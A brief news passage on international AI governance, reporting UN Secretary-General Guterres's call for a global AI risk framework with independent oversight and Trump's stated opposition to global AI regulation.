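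On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. His call doesn't bind any government, and both the United States and China can veto a Security Council resolution. Four days earlier in Shenzhen, Trump had said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).
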